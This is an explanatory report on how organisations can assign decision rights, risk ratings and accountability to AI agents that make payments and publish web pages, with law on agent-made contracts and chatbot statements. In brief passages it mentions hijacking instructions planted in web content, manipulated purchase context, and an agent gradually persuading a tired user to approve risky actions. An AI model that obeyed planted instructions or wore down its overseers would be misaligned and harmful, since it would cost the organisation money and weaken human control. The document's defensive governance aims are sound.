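# Allocating decision rights and accountability for AI agents that spend budgets and publish content

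## What is handed over when an AI agent may spend and publish

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, it chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools, such as a payment account, an advertising account or the publishing side of a website. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) defines "agentic AI" roughly as systems that split an objective into smaller tasks, call tools, check the results and change their plans accordingly.

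Every organisation has some arrangement for who may commit its money and who may speak in its name, usually a mix of job titles, signing limits and an editor's habit of reading things before they go out. These arrangements depend on the volume being small enough for somebody to look, though few people write that assumption down. An AI agent can make hundreds of payments and publish hundreds of pages in a day, and nobody looks at most of them. The organisation therefore has to work out again which decisions it is handing over and who answers for the result.

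### What agents can do with accounts

On 20 March 2026 Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, let outside agents such as Claude and ChatGPT create posts, build pages and manage comments on its customers' websites. For most of the previous six months, connected agents could only read site data, for example to answer questions about a site's content or retrieve its traffic figures, according to The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026). The new access requires human approval at every step. It also follows the site's existing permissions and roles, according to Nicastro's *WordPress.com Enables AI Agents to Write & Manage Content*, so an agent working through a junior writer's account should be able to do only what that writer can.

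The equivalent for money is still being developed. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes several products that let an agent pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol keeps signed records of what a person wanted, what purchase the agent put together and what was paid. Mastercard and Visa are fitting agent purchases into their card networks, and a new foundation with 40 members is backing a protocol that lets software pay for a web service in the same exchange as its request for data. Thoughtworks also repeats press reports that Alipay's AI payment service handled 120 million transactions in a week, but shoppers made those purchases through a conversation, so the figure is little evidence about agents that spend a company's budget unattended. In a speech that CNA reported on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that agents in commerce typically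 recommend products, though this could change quickly.

### How many organisations use them

The surveys need some care, because "adoption" can mean a working system or three people trying something out.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries conducted in May and June, gives a better figure for actual use. Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent of respondents said that theirs was scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share was 22 percent and had barely moved. These figures exclude a further third of respondents at the large organisations, who said that theirs were only experimenting or piloting. "Scaling" is still a fairly low bar. In the survey's previous edition, McKinsey (2025) explained it as deployment and adoption within at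 least one business function, and most of those who met it did so in just one or two.

The Cambridge survey found 52 percent of 352 finance firms in "active adoption" of agentic AI, but this includes the 29 percent that were running pilots. Only 23 percent were at more mature stages. CNA reported that the 52 percent were "already using" agentic AI. *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), from Cambridge's own business school, more accurately describes them as "already experimenting". Firms volunteered for the survey and rated themselves, between October 2025 and January 2026, and the Cambridge centre warns that those keener on AI may have been more likely to reply.

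None of these numbers separates agents that can pay or publish from agents that write code or search documents. The closest data is McKinsey's breakdown by function, reported in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Of all respondents, 8 percent reported scaling agents in marketing and sales and 5 percent in strategy and corporate finance, compared with 12 percent in IT. So large companies commonly run agents somewhere, but relatively few run them at scale in the departments that buy advertising or manage money. Retail is a partial exception, since respondents in consumer goods and retail most often placed their agents in marketing and sales.

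### Two hundred payments and two hundred pages

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a retailer's agent spends $10,000 a day on things like advertising slots, product photographs and small orders from suppliers. It makes about 200 payments a day, averaging $50 each. It also publishes about 200 pages a day, mostly product descriptions and buying guides. Over a year, this comes to $3.65 million, about 73,000 payments and about 73,000 pages.

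Could somebody just check it all? One employee who did nothing else for an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each item. In 72 seconds a person can see that an invoice carries a plausible amount and a familiar supplier's name. She can't find out whether the retailer needed the goods, or whether the page about a child's car seat gives the right weight limit. The retailer could hire ten checkers, of course, but then it has rebuilt much of the department that the agent was supposed to relieve. (Breeden, too, thinks it unlikely that a person can stand behind every agent action.)

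The retailer has given the agent a set of decision rights. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular kind of decision for an organisation, such as choosing a supplier or publishing a page for customers. A clerk who finds the company card in a drawer can buy things with it, but he has no decision right because nobody has given him the authority to decide what to buy.

### The four steps of a decision

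"The agent decides what to buy" hides several acts that different people could perform. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split any decision in an organisation into four steps:

- **Initiation:** somebody proposes a use of resources or a contract.
- **Ratification:** somebody chooses which proposals will go ahead.
- **Implementation:** somebody carries out what the ratifier chose.
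- **Monitoring:** somebody measures how well the deciders did and rewards them accordingly.

The same people usually initiate and implement a decision, and Fama and Jensen call these two steps "decision management." They call ratification and monitoring "decision control."

Fama and Jensen asked why large companies survive when their managers mostly spend other people's money. If a project fails, the shareholders take the loss and the manager keeps his salary, so managers will tend to drift from what the owners want. Their answer was that surviving organisations give management and control of the same decision to different people. The person who proposes and builds a factory, for example, is not the only one who decides whether it should go ahead and whether it was a success. They found the same pattern in large professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits.

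They also say that separation is a waste of effort in a small firm where one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge. It is efficient for those people to propose, approve, carry out and check decisions. Everybody is protected because the same people own the firm, so a bad decision costs them their own money. A sole trader who runs an agent on her own savings is close to this case and can reasonably keep every control herself.

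The agent owns no share of the retailer and loses nothing on a bad payment, so the small firm's remedy of making the decider bear the loss isn't available. The remaining remedy is to separate proposing decisions from approving them. Fama and Jensen's argument for separation requires only that the decider's choices can depart from the owner's interests. They had self-interested managers in mind, but an agent's choices can depart from those interests without any self-interest. The retailer may have given it a badly chosen target, or someone may have fed it false information. Thoughtworks reports, for example, that researchers testing Google's protocol manipulated the context on which a purchasing decision rested. Letting the agent approve its own proposals doesn't help with either problem.

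The argument also applies to the people around the agent. If the marketing manager sets the agent's targets, writes its rules and reports on its results, one person again holds both management and control, and her bonus may depend on how the results look.

### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

If the retailer keeps ratification with a person, who must click "approve" on each payment, it may still not have kept control. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows much less than her subordinate can always overrule him, but mostly she won't, because she would be guessing.

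In their model a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and raising *E* costs her time and effort. The subordinate learns it with probability *e*. If the superior knows, she picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, since a blind pick of her own might turn out very badly. His favourite is worth on average *αB* to her, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his aims fit hers. Her expected payoff is therefore

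*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − (the cost of learning).

The middle term is the rubber stamp. Some made-up values show how much can depend on it. Suppose the subordinate knows the facts 90 percent of the time. A diligent superior, who also knows them 90 percent of the time, gets 0.98*B* before costs if *α* is 0.9 and 0.95*B* if *α* is 0.5, so it matters little to her whether his aims match hers. An overloaded superior, who knows the facts 10 percent of the time, gets 0.83*B* if *α* is 0.9 and 0.51*B* if *α* is 0.5. The subordinate is then the real decider in 81 percent of cases, even though the superior's formal authority is unchanged.

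The person with 72 seconds per item is this overloaded superior. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority downwards, and the retailer's agent creates both. In a footnote, they mention that one way a superior might raise *α* is to enforce rules that restrict what the subordinate may do. This is probably the most useful line in the paper for the retailer, because if nobody can know much about each payment, it is better to put effort into narrowing the payments the agent can propose.

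The model fits software imperfectly, and the differences have opposing effects. Much of the paper is about initiative. A subordinate works harder at finding good projects when his boss cannot overrule him, which is a reason to give him formal authority. An AI agent presumably doesn't need this incentive, so the retailer can keep the right to overrule it without reducing its effort. But the model also assumes that a subordinate who knows nothing proposes nothing, while an AI agent may fill a gap in its knowledge with a confident purchase order. In the Cambridge survey, 70 percent of finance firms named hallucinations and unreliable outputs as a risk. Such errors make rubber-stamping an agent's proposals worse than the formula suggests.

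### When nobody reviews each case

If a person can't meaningfully ratify each payment, the retailer can stop pretending that one does and have a manager ratify a rule in advance, for instance that the agent may reorder packaging from four named suppliers. Every payment that fits the rule then goes through. This arrangement keeps all four steps but moves two of them.

| Step | A person reviews each payment | Standing rules |
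|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The agent proposes a $50 order | The agent proposes a $50 order |
| Ratification | A manager approves that order | A manager has already approved a rule that covers it |
| Implementation | The agent pays after the approval | The agent pays at once |
| Monitoring | The manager learns about the agent from the proposals that cross her desk | Somebody checks records and a share of completed orders afterwards |

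Approving a rule is harder than approving a payment. A manager reviewing one order has the facts or can get them. When she approves a rule, she approves orders nobody has thought of yet, including some that meet its wording but defeat its purpose. She also approves their combined effect. Thoughtworks gives the example of ten purchases that each follow the rules but together leave a company dependent on one supplier, which a review of any single purchase would not reveal. Publishing has a similar difficulty, since one wrong line in a product page template can be on 200 pages by the evening.

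Monitoring changes as well. A manager who reviews every order also sees what the agent gets wrong. Once she stops, the retailer has to build another way to find errors, and it finds them only after customers have read the page and the supplier has been paid. If the retailer checks once a day, the agent can spend up to $10,000 and publish up to 200 pages before anybody looks. A fault that goes unnoticed for a week can affect $70,000 of spending and 1,400 pages.

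### Able, permitted, answerable

People who set up an agent tend to confuse what it is able to do, what it is permitted to do and who is answerable for it. The agent is *able* to do whatever its passwords, cards and connections let it do. It is *permitted* to do what its mandate allows. A mandate is the written, time-limited statement of what an agent may do, with which money, towards which parties and for what purpose. Google's protocol uses the word more narrowly, for its signed payment records. The person who is *answerable* has to explain what happened and take the consequences.

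If the retailer's card would clear $40,000 in a day, the agent can spend four times what it is permitted to spend, and the retailer relies on it to follow instructions and stay within the permitted amount. Lowering the card's limit to that amount closes the gap. It doesn't prevent wrong payments that the agent is both able and permitted to make, such as a $50 order to an approved supplier for goods it chose because of a doctored web page. Thoughtworks observes that such a payment can pass every conventional control.

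Somebody has to answer for that order, and it can't be the agent, which has nothing to lose. The obvious candidate is the manager named on the mandate, but blaming her will not improve the next order if she never had the information or the means to change what the agent did. In that case she has formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, but very little real authority. Finance firms and their supervisors have not settled who should be accountable for AI either. In the Cambridge survey, the largest group of regulators, 38 percent, put primary responsibility on the regulated firm. Only 18 percent of the firms agreed, and 35 percent preferred to decide case by case.

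## Deciding what the agent may do alone

Whoever sets up the retailer's agent has to break its job into separate decisions and settle, for each one, whether the agent may make it without asking. Standing rules that simply allow the agent to "buy" and "publish" are too broad, because buying includes both reordering packing tape and wiring a deposit to a factory unknown to anyone at the company.

### From a list of decisions to a grant of authority

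The retailer first goes through each of the agent's accounts and lists every kind of action the account allows. A job description is a poor source for this list because it covers only what the agent is supposed to do. An advertising account used to adjust bids may also let its holder start new campaigns, replace the payment card and invite other users. Some entries will be too broad and need splitting because the cases under them deserve different treatment. "Publish a product page", for example, covers both the page for a mug and the page for a child's car seat.

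For each decision on the list, the retailer then writes down who takes each of Fama and Jensen's four steps: who proposes, who approves, who carries out and who checks. The agent can take some of these steps without the others. For example, it can find a new supplier and draft the order, while a buyer decides whether to send it.

Next the retailer rates the decision on the criteria below and gives it one of four labels:

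- Alone: the agent proposes the action and carries it out under a rule that a manager approved earlier. Somebody checks a share of the results afterwards.
- Alone and reported: the same, except that a named person hears of every case soon enough to limit the damage.
- With approval: the agent prepares the action but cannot carry it out until a person or an independent system allows it.
- Never: the agent can neither carry out the action nor submit it for approval, and its accounts lack the power to do it.

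The agent is not allowed even to ask for a bigger budget, because if it asks every morning, it will eventually ask when the manager is too tired or busy to consider the request carefully. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists as an open problem the risk that an agent whose goal conflicts with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The manager can still raise the budget on her own initiative.

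Finally, the retailer writes down the result and the reasons for it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, proposes a registry of what the team has delegated, at what level, why, and how the work has gone so far. It warns that organisations under productivity pressure keep raising the level of delegation. When the reason for a rule is written down, anyone who wants to loosen the rule at least has to disagree with that reason.

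The list will have gaps. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends denying an action by default when an agent attempts something new for which no approval policy exists. For the retailer, any decision missing from the list therefore counts as "never" until somebody adds it.

### What makes a decision risky

*Size of loss* is the worst plausible result of one wrong action, which can differ greatly from the amount spent. A page costs almost nothing to publish, but a wrong weight limit on it could injure a child.

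*Reversibility* is whether the retailer can undo an action. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that sends emails to outsiders. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), also counts financial trades and database deletions as irreversible, and drafting an email as reversible. Splitting a decision often helps, since the agent can draft alone and leave the sending to somebody else. The retailer should also ask whether undoing the action would undo its effects. It can take a wrong page down in seconds, but some customers will already have acted on it.

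An action also gets harder to undo once *an outsider gains a claim*. IMDA's examples are entering into a contract or a sale. A manager can correct an agent's wrong figure in next week's budget without anyone else's agreement, but if the agent has sent a supplier an order for that amount, the retailer may need the supplier's consent to cancel, or have to pay a fee.

*Public reach* is the number of people who see the action before anybody corrects it. A mistaken page can have thousands of readers, most of whom won't report the error, whereas a mistaken payment usually has one recipient, who may well point it out.

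*Novelty of the counterparty* matters because the retailer has no past invoices to compare with a new supplier's. An unfamiliar counterparty may also be trying to mislead the agent. IMDA considers failure more likely when an agent interacts with outside systems, since unvetted web content can carry instructions meant to hijack the agent.

The last criterion is *how soon an error would show*. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, explain that agents do well at software engineering because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. They struggle most in fields without such immediate checks, such as law and long-range planning. Delay also multiplies the cost of whatever goes wrong. For an error that costs a steady amount each day,

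total loss = (loss per day) × (days until somebody notices and stops it).

If an agent moves money between advertising campaigns in a way that wastes $300 a day, and someone notices the next morning, the mistake costs $300. But an unneeded subscription at $20 a day costs $1,800 if no one notices it until a quarterly review 90 days later.

It's tempting to score each criterion from 1 to 5 and add up the scores. Changing the agent's own spending limit would then come out as one of the safest decisions on the list: no money moves, a manager can change the limit back, no outsider has a claim and the public sees nothing. Yet that change could make every other limit worthless. One sufficiently bad answer should be able to settle the label, however mild the others are. (IMDA describes risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists factors that affect each, but gives no formula for combining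 them.)

### The retailer's decision matrix

The ratings below are judgements about the hypothetical retailer. A pharmacy or a bank would rate several of these decisions differently.

| Decision | Loss from one error | Can the retailer undo it? | Outsider gains a claim? | Public reach | New party? | Error shows within | The agent may act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move money between running campaigns | Small | Yes, except money already spent | No | Some | No | A day | Alone |
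| Reorder a listed item from a known supplier | Small | Often, by returning it | Yes, a small one | None | No | Days | Alone |
| Publish a product page from checked data | Small | Mostly | Rarely | Some | No | Days | Alone |
| Publish a buying guide | Medium | Partly | Rarely | Wide | No | Weeks | Alone and reported |
| Change a price within a manager's band | Medium | Not for completed sales | Yes, each buyer | Wide | No | Hours or days | Alone and reported |
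| Take out a contract that renews | Medium | Often only at the end of the term | Yes | None | Sometimes | Months | With approval |
| Pay a new supplier | Medium | Rarely | Yes | None | Yes | Weeks | With approval |
| Publish a health or safety claim | Large | Not once a reader has relied on it | Possibly | Wide | No | Months | With approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Large | Rarely | No | None | In effect, yes | Weeks | Never |
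| Change its own limits or delete its own records | No upper bound | The setting, but not what followed | No | None | No | Perhaps never | Never |

The agent can move money between campaigns alone because the day's total spending stays the same and a poor choice shows up in the sales figures by the next morning. This applies only to campaigns that a person has launched, since a new campaign puts a new message before the public. Reordering is similarly low-risk. If the agent buys the wrong size of box from a supplier the retailer has used for years, the retailer loses perhaps $50 and can probably return the boxes.

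The agent can publish product pages without approval, even though they look more dangerous because they are public. It only arranges facts from a record that somebody has already checked, and the usual result of a mistake is a returned mug. Changing the template behind the pages is a separate decision that needs approval, because one edit changes all 200 pages.

In a buying guide, the agent judges which pushchair is best for a small flat. There's no record to check that judgement against, and a poor recommendation may take weeks to show in the returns, so the content manager gets a daily list of new guides and can take any of them down. The sales manager is told of each price change as it happens. She can correct a wrong price for the next customer, but probably not for people who have already paid. The agent may therefore set prices alone only within a band narrow enough that the retailer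 could tolerate the worst price in it for a few hours. A price outside the band needs approval.

A $15 contract that renews commits the retailer to further payments until somebody remembers to cancel it, so a person should check the term before the agent agrees to it.

Once the buyer approves a new supplier, it joins the list of known suppliers and the agent can reorder from it without asking her. It's therefore worth her time to check that the company exists before she approves it.

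Health and safety claims need approval because the harm from an error can be severe and slow to appear. A parent who trusts a wrong weight limit may not discover the error until an accident, if at all.

The agent should never change a supplier's bank details, because a forged email asking for this is an obvious way to steal from a company that pays automatically. The supplier's name stays the same, so the next payment looks routine. An employee should confirm any change by phoning the supplier on a number the retailer already has. The agent should also never change its own limits, because the other nine labels depend on them. It should never delete its records, because then nobody can find out what it did.

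Before adopting the matrix, the retailer should count the approvals it will produce. Suppose 4 of the day's 200 payments go to new suppliers, 10 of the 200 pages make a health or safety claim, and the agent proposes one renewing contract. At ten minutes each, which is enough to phone a supplier or read a safety label, these 15 requests take two and a half hours. If 60 pages a day made such claims, those alone would take ten hours, and the approver would soon be approving them without checking. The retailer would then have to hire more approvers or limit the number of claims the agent makes.

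### What Singapore asks of organisations

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced a governance framework for agentic AI in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) presents it as guidance for organisations, under which humans remain ultimately accountable. A revised version, dated 20 May, incorporated feedback from more than 60 companies and added several of their cases.

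IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide for itself how to act. It advises organisations to limit the action-space by giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires. They can limit autonomy by making the agent follow a set procedure instead of devising its own. They should also have a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. An agent's authority should have a scope and an end date, and the agent should not be able to pass it on. As a rule of thumb, employees should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have.

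IMDA also prefers limits that the agent can't bypass. If an agent must not use a tool, the organisation should block the tool instead of writing "do not use this" in the agent's instructions.

IMDA advises requiring human approval before sensitive actions. These can include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and actions for which the user has set a boundary, such as purchases above a certain amount. Its examples of irreversible actions include "sending communications" and "making payments". This probably means that payments as a class should have a checkpoint somewhere, which could be the approval of a new supplier or of a rule. A literal reading would require a person to approve all 200 of the retailer's payments, and arguably all 200 pages. But IMDA offers the list as examples, and elsewhere it describes a person approving only critical steps, such as a payment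 above a set amount. It also concedes that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale.

Dayos, a Singapore software company, has drawn up a matrix similar to the retailer's for its own IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Password resets, access requests and status inquiries make up 60 percent of requests. The agent resolves these with the person who asked, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30 percent, such as corrections to the links between systems, need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include changes to security and permissions.

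The retailer would do well to adopt the question about human review. Dayos's rating of password resets as fully reversible is harder to accept, because if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it back won't undo the exposure of whatever he read. The case also reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate, so it shows that a company can run such a scheme but provides little evidence of how much harm the scheme prevents.

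Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, applies the same idea to payments. Before each monthly payroll run, the HR director issues the agent a digital credential that sets out which employee records it may use, the rules for expense claims and a limit on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. This lets the director approve a month of payments at once. Payroll is an easy case because the company knows nearly every payee and amount beforehand. The retailer's agent is harder to authorize in advance, since part of its job is to find things that nobody has listed.

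### Levels of autonomy

Many organisations describe an agent by a single level instead. The idea is old: *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Feng and his co-authors define five levels by what is left for the user to do:

1. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
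2. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent.
3. A consultant gives preferences and expertise when the agent asks.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

They argue that the level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A vendor's announcement of a better model is therefore not by itself a reason for the retailer to drop an approval requirement. They consider level 4 ideal for work with many low-stakes decisions, which describes most of what the retailer's agent does.

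But a single level for the whole agent hides the differences that the matrix records. The retailer's agent runs close to level 5 when it reorders tape and at level 4 when it finds a new supplier. The scale has no place for "never", because it measures how involved the user is, not what the agent's tools can do. Feng and colleagues draw this distinction with the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but might run unsupervised all day, while one with many powerful tools might keep stopping to ask.

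They also leave open how an agent can reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. The matrix leaves the agent with little of that judgement to make, because people have sorted the decisions in advance and the payment system can detect a new supplier without the agent's help. The problem remains for text, where something still has to identify a sentence about a pillow as a health claim.

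*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a scale that fits the matrix better: observe, propose, act after approval, act alone within bounds, and delegate bounded authority to others. Delegation is easy to overlook. If the retailer's agent can delegate page writing to a second agent, the retailer has to decide whether the second agent may publish those pages. IMDA's advice that authority should not be transferable suggests that, by default, it may not.

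The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one in which human and AI collaborate as equals at level 3, as well as the one in which the user is a consultant at that level. A vendor who advertises a "level 3 agent" therefore tells the retailer very little unless they also name the scale.

### Harm that builds up from permitted actions

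The most serious objection to a matrix is that it judges one action at a time. If the retailer had let the agent change any price by up to 5 percent a day, the agent could have cut the price of a $100 item to $59.87 in ten days without making a single forbidden change. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that actions can each pass their own check and together violate the organisation's overall policy.

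The objection is right if the matrix is the only control. Better wording can solve part of the problem. If the band is 10 percent either side of a reference price that only a manager can change, the $100 item can't fall below $90 however often the agent adjusts it. For each decision marked "alone", the retailer should ask what would happen if the agent made it 200 times today, or every day for a month. Repeated campaign decisions might put the whole budget behind one product, so the rule should also cap any one campaign's share of the week's spending.

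Other cases require a record of the agent's earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains that a check can detect a cumulative breach only if it considers the proposed action together with earlier ones. A cumulative limit does this for spending by capping the total over a period or for one supplier. The matrix is still necessary, because without a list of what the agent may do, nobody knows which totals to track.

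This reply has a gap, since people set totals only for the combinations they have thought of. Say the retailer buys a lamp for $40, spends about $4 on advertising per sale, and sells it for $50, making $6. The agent cuts the price to $45, which is inside the band. It also moves advertising money to the lamp, which raises the advertising cost to $8 per sale, and reorders stock from a known supplier. The retailer now loses $3 on every lamp and sells more of them. Each of the three decisions stayed within its own rule, and a cap on any one of them might not have prevented the loss. A daily figure for profit per product would show the loss, but somebody would need the job of reading it and the authority to act.

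## Naming who answers for the agent's decisions

The retailer loses $3 on every sale of the lamp, though nobody there made an obvious mistake. Before the agent starts work, the retailer has to make a named person responsible for noticing and stopping such losses. It also has to keep some other jobs from that person, because a manager who chooses the agent's targets, sets its limits and checks its results is judging her own work.

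### Four roles

The accountable owner is the named person who must explain and answer for what the agent does within its mandate. This should be the person who wants the result, which at the retailer is the marketing manager. The IT department shouldn't get the role just because it installed the agent, since IT staff can mostly tell only whether the software is running, not whether the retailer needed 40 more product photographs.

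| Role | At the retailer | Decides | Should be unable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Marketing manager | What the agent should achieve, and whether it is worth keeping | Raise the agent's limits |
| Limit setter | Finance director for money, product safety manager for claims on pages | How much the agent may spend, and which actions need approval | Earn a bonus on the agent's sales |
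| Operator | IT team | How to configure, run and repair the agent | Change its targets or limits |
| Independent checker | Internal auditor, who reports to the board | Which payments and pages to examine | Give the agent instructions |

Anyone listed in the table may stop the agent, but only the limit setter may let it spend more. The buyer, the content manager and the sales manager each keep their tasks from the decision matrix and answer for them. For example, if the buyer approves a supplier that doesn't exist, she has to explain the approval.

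The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a similar division for companies that build general-purpose AI models. The code separates risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It doesn't apply to retailers, and its roles match theirs only loosely. But it also requires companies to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. That requirement is worth copying, because a marketing manager who can't see the agent's daily results can hardly answer for its decisions.

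The retailer should name one owner, because three joint owners can each assume that another has read an alert. The owner needs a deputy, since the agent keeps running while she is on holiday. When she leaves the company, her successor should sign the mandate or the agent should stop. Otherwise the agent may run for months without an owner before the retailer notices.

A shop with four employees can't fill all these roles. Under Fama and Jensen's exception for small firms, the proprietor can own the agent and set its limits herself. An outside bookkeeper who reviews the payments every month would still catch things she has stopped noticing.

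### Segregation of duties

Segregation of duties is an old accounting rule under which no one person may request, approve and execute the same payment. A clerk who can add a supplier, approve its invoice and release the money can invent a company and pay it. If those powers are split among three people, the clerk needs accomplices, and an honest error has to get past more than one person.

PYMNTS, a trade publication, warns that an AI agent able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments can undo this protection, though it gives no figures for actual losses. A company could give an agent all three powers gradually. The purchasing department might let it add suppliers to save typing, accounts might let it match invoices to orders, and somebody might later connect it to the bank. Each decision makes sense for that department's own work, but together they mean that a forged invoice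 has to get past only one check by one system.

Splitting the work among several agents may not help much. If each check misses one forged invoice in ten, two independent checks would together miss one in a hundred. But if the second agent runs on the same model, has similar instructions and reads the same invoice, it will probably miss whatever the first missed, and the pair may miss nearly one in ten. The second check helps much more if it uses different information, such as a warehouse record showing that the goods arrived.

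Employees can also use the agent to get around the rule. A junior marketer who isn't allowed to approve orders could ask the agent to place one, and if the agent acts on its own broad permissions, the order goes through. IMDA's rule of thumb, that employees should not give an agent more authority than they have, covers this case. To enforce it, the payment system has to check both who made the request and which agent is acting.

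At the retailer, the agent requests a payment, and a payment system outside the agent compares each request with a standing rule that the finance director has already approved. The payment provider then releases the money, using credentials that the agent never holds. Somebody in finance, rather than the buyer, should check and enter a new supplier's bank details. If the buyer could approve a supplier, enter its bank details and tell the agent to order from it, she could pay an invented company without handling the payment herself.

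Pages have an equivalent. If the agent can edit the checked record behind its product pages, it can approve its own claims.

### Contracts the agent makes

These roles are internal, so a supplier who is owed money will pursue the company, whoever inside it owns the agent. In most US states, the starting point is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), a model law that applies where a state has enacted it and the parties have agreed to deal electronically. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start an action, or respond to one, without a person's review. If a company's computer sends a purchase order by itself, the order counts as the company's. The drafters reasoned that such an agent is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. Under the Maine Legislature's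 *Automated transaction*, Maine's version of one section of the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing.

So the retailer can't refuse to pay a photographer on the ground that nobody looked at the order. The Act leaves most other questions, including the terms of the contract, to ordinary law. It does let an individual undo an error she made while dealing with a company's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. A customer who types 10 instead of 1 could use this rule against the retailer. The retailer can't use it when its own agent makes the same mistake, and must rely on any error-checking procedure it agreed with the supplier or on the general law of mistake.

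The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. They foresaw that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

The law of mistake usually depends on what the other party knew, which is hard to apply when computers trade on both sides. The leading case is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020). In April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Offers on its platform became scarce, and its system wrongly classified two customers as unable to cover their loans. It closed their positions by buying Ethereum at the best price on offer, which was 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate. The seller was a trading firm called B2C2, whose director had programmed that price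 as a fallback so that his software would always have a price to use. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

A majority of the court upheld the contracts. Under the common law of mistake, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a term and the other knows it. Nobody on either side knew the trades were happening, so the judges asked what the programmer had known from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. They would also consider what a person running the program knew, if that person learned of a mistake and left the program running to exploit it. B2C2's director had not foreseen the mistake or intended to profit from one. In any case, the customers were mistaken about how the platform would behave, which was not a term of the contract.

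The court tied this reasoning to deterministic programs, which give the same output for the same input. An AI agent may give different outputs, and perhaps nobody at the retailer chose the price it offered. A court might look to whoever wrote the agent's instructions, but *Quoine* doesn't settle that. The point about later knowledge probably applies to AI agents more easily. If the operator learns on Monday that a supplier's price list is missing a zero, and leaves the agent buying until Friday, the retailer will struggle to claim it didn't know.

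Quoine had also posted a notice on its website saying that it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court found nothing in the contract that gave Quoine this right. A retailer that wants to be able to undo its agent's strange purchases should therefore put a cancellation period in its supplier contracts, since a notice on its website may not be binding.

### Statements and injuries

The best-known decision on who answers for what an agent publishes is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares and was told that customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applying after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's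 information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The retailer could face similar liability if a customer relied on a false statement in a buying guide, and a correct statement elsewhere on the site might not protect it. But the tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It did not say how much care would have been enough, or hold that a company is liable for every false statement regardless of the care it took. It also did not decide whether contract terms could have protected the airline, which never produced the terms it relied on. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.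 In a post to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described it as low-level and "only rather superficially analyzed".

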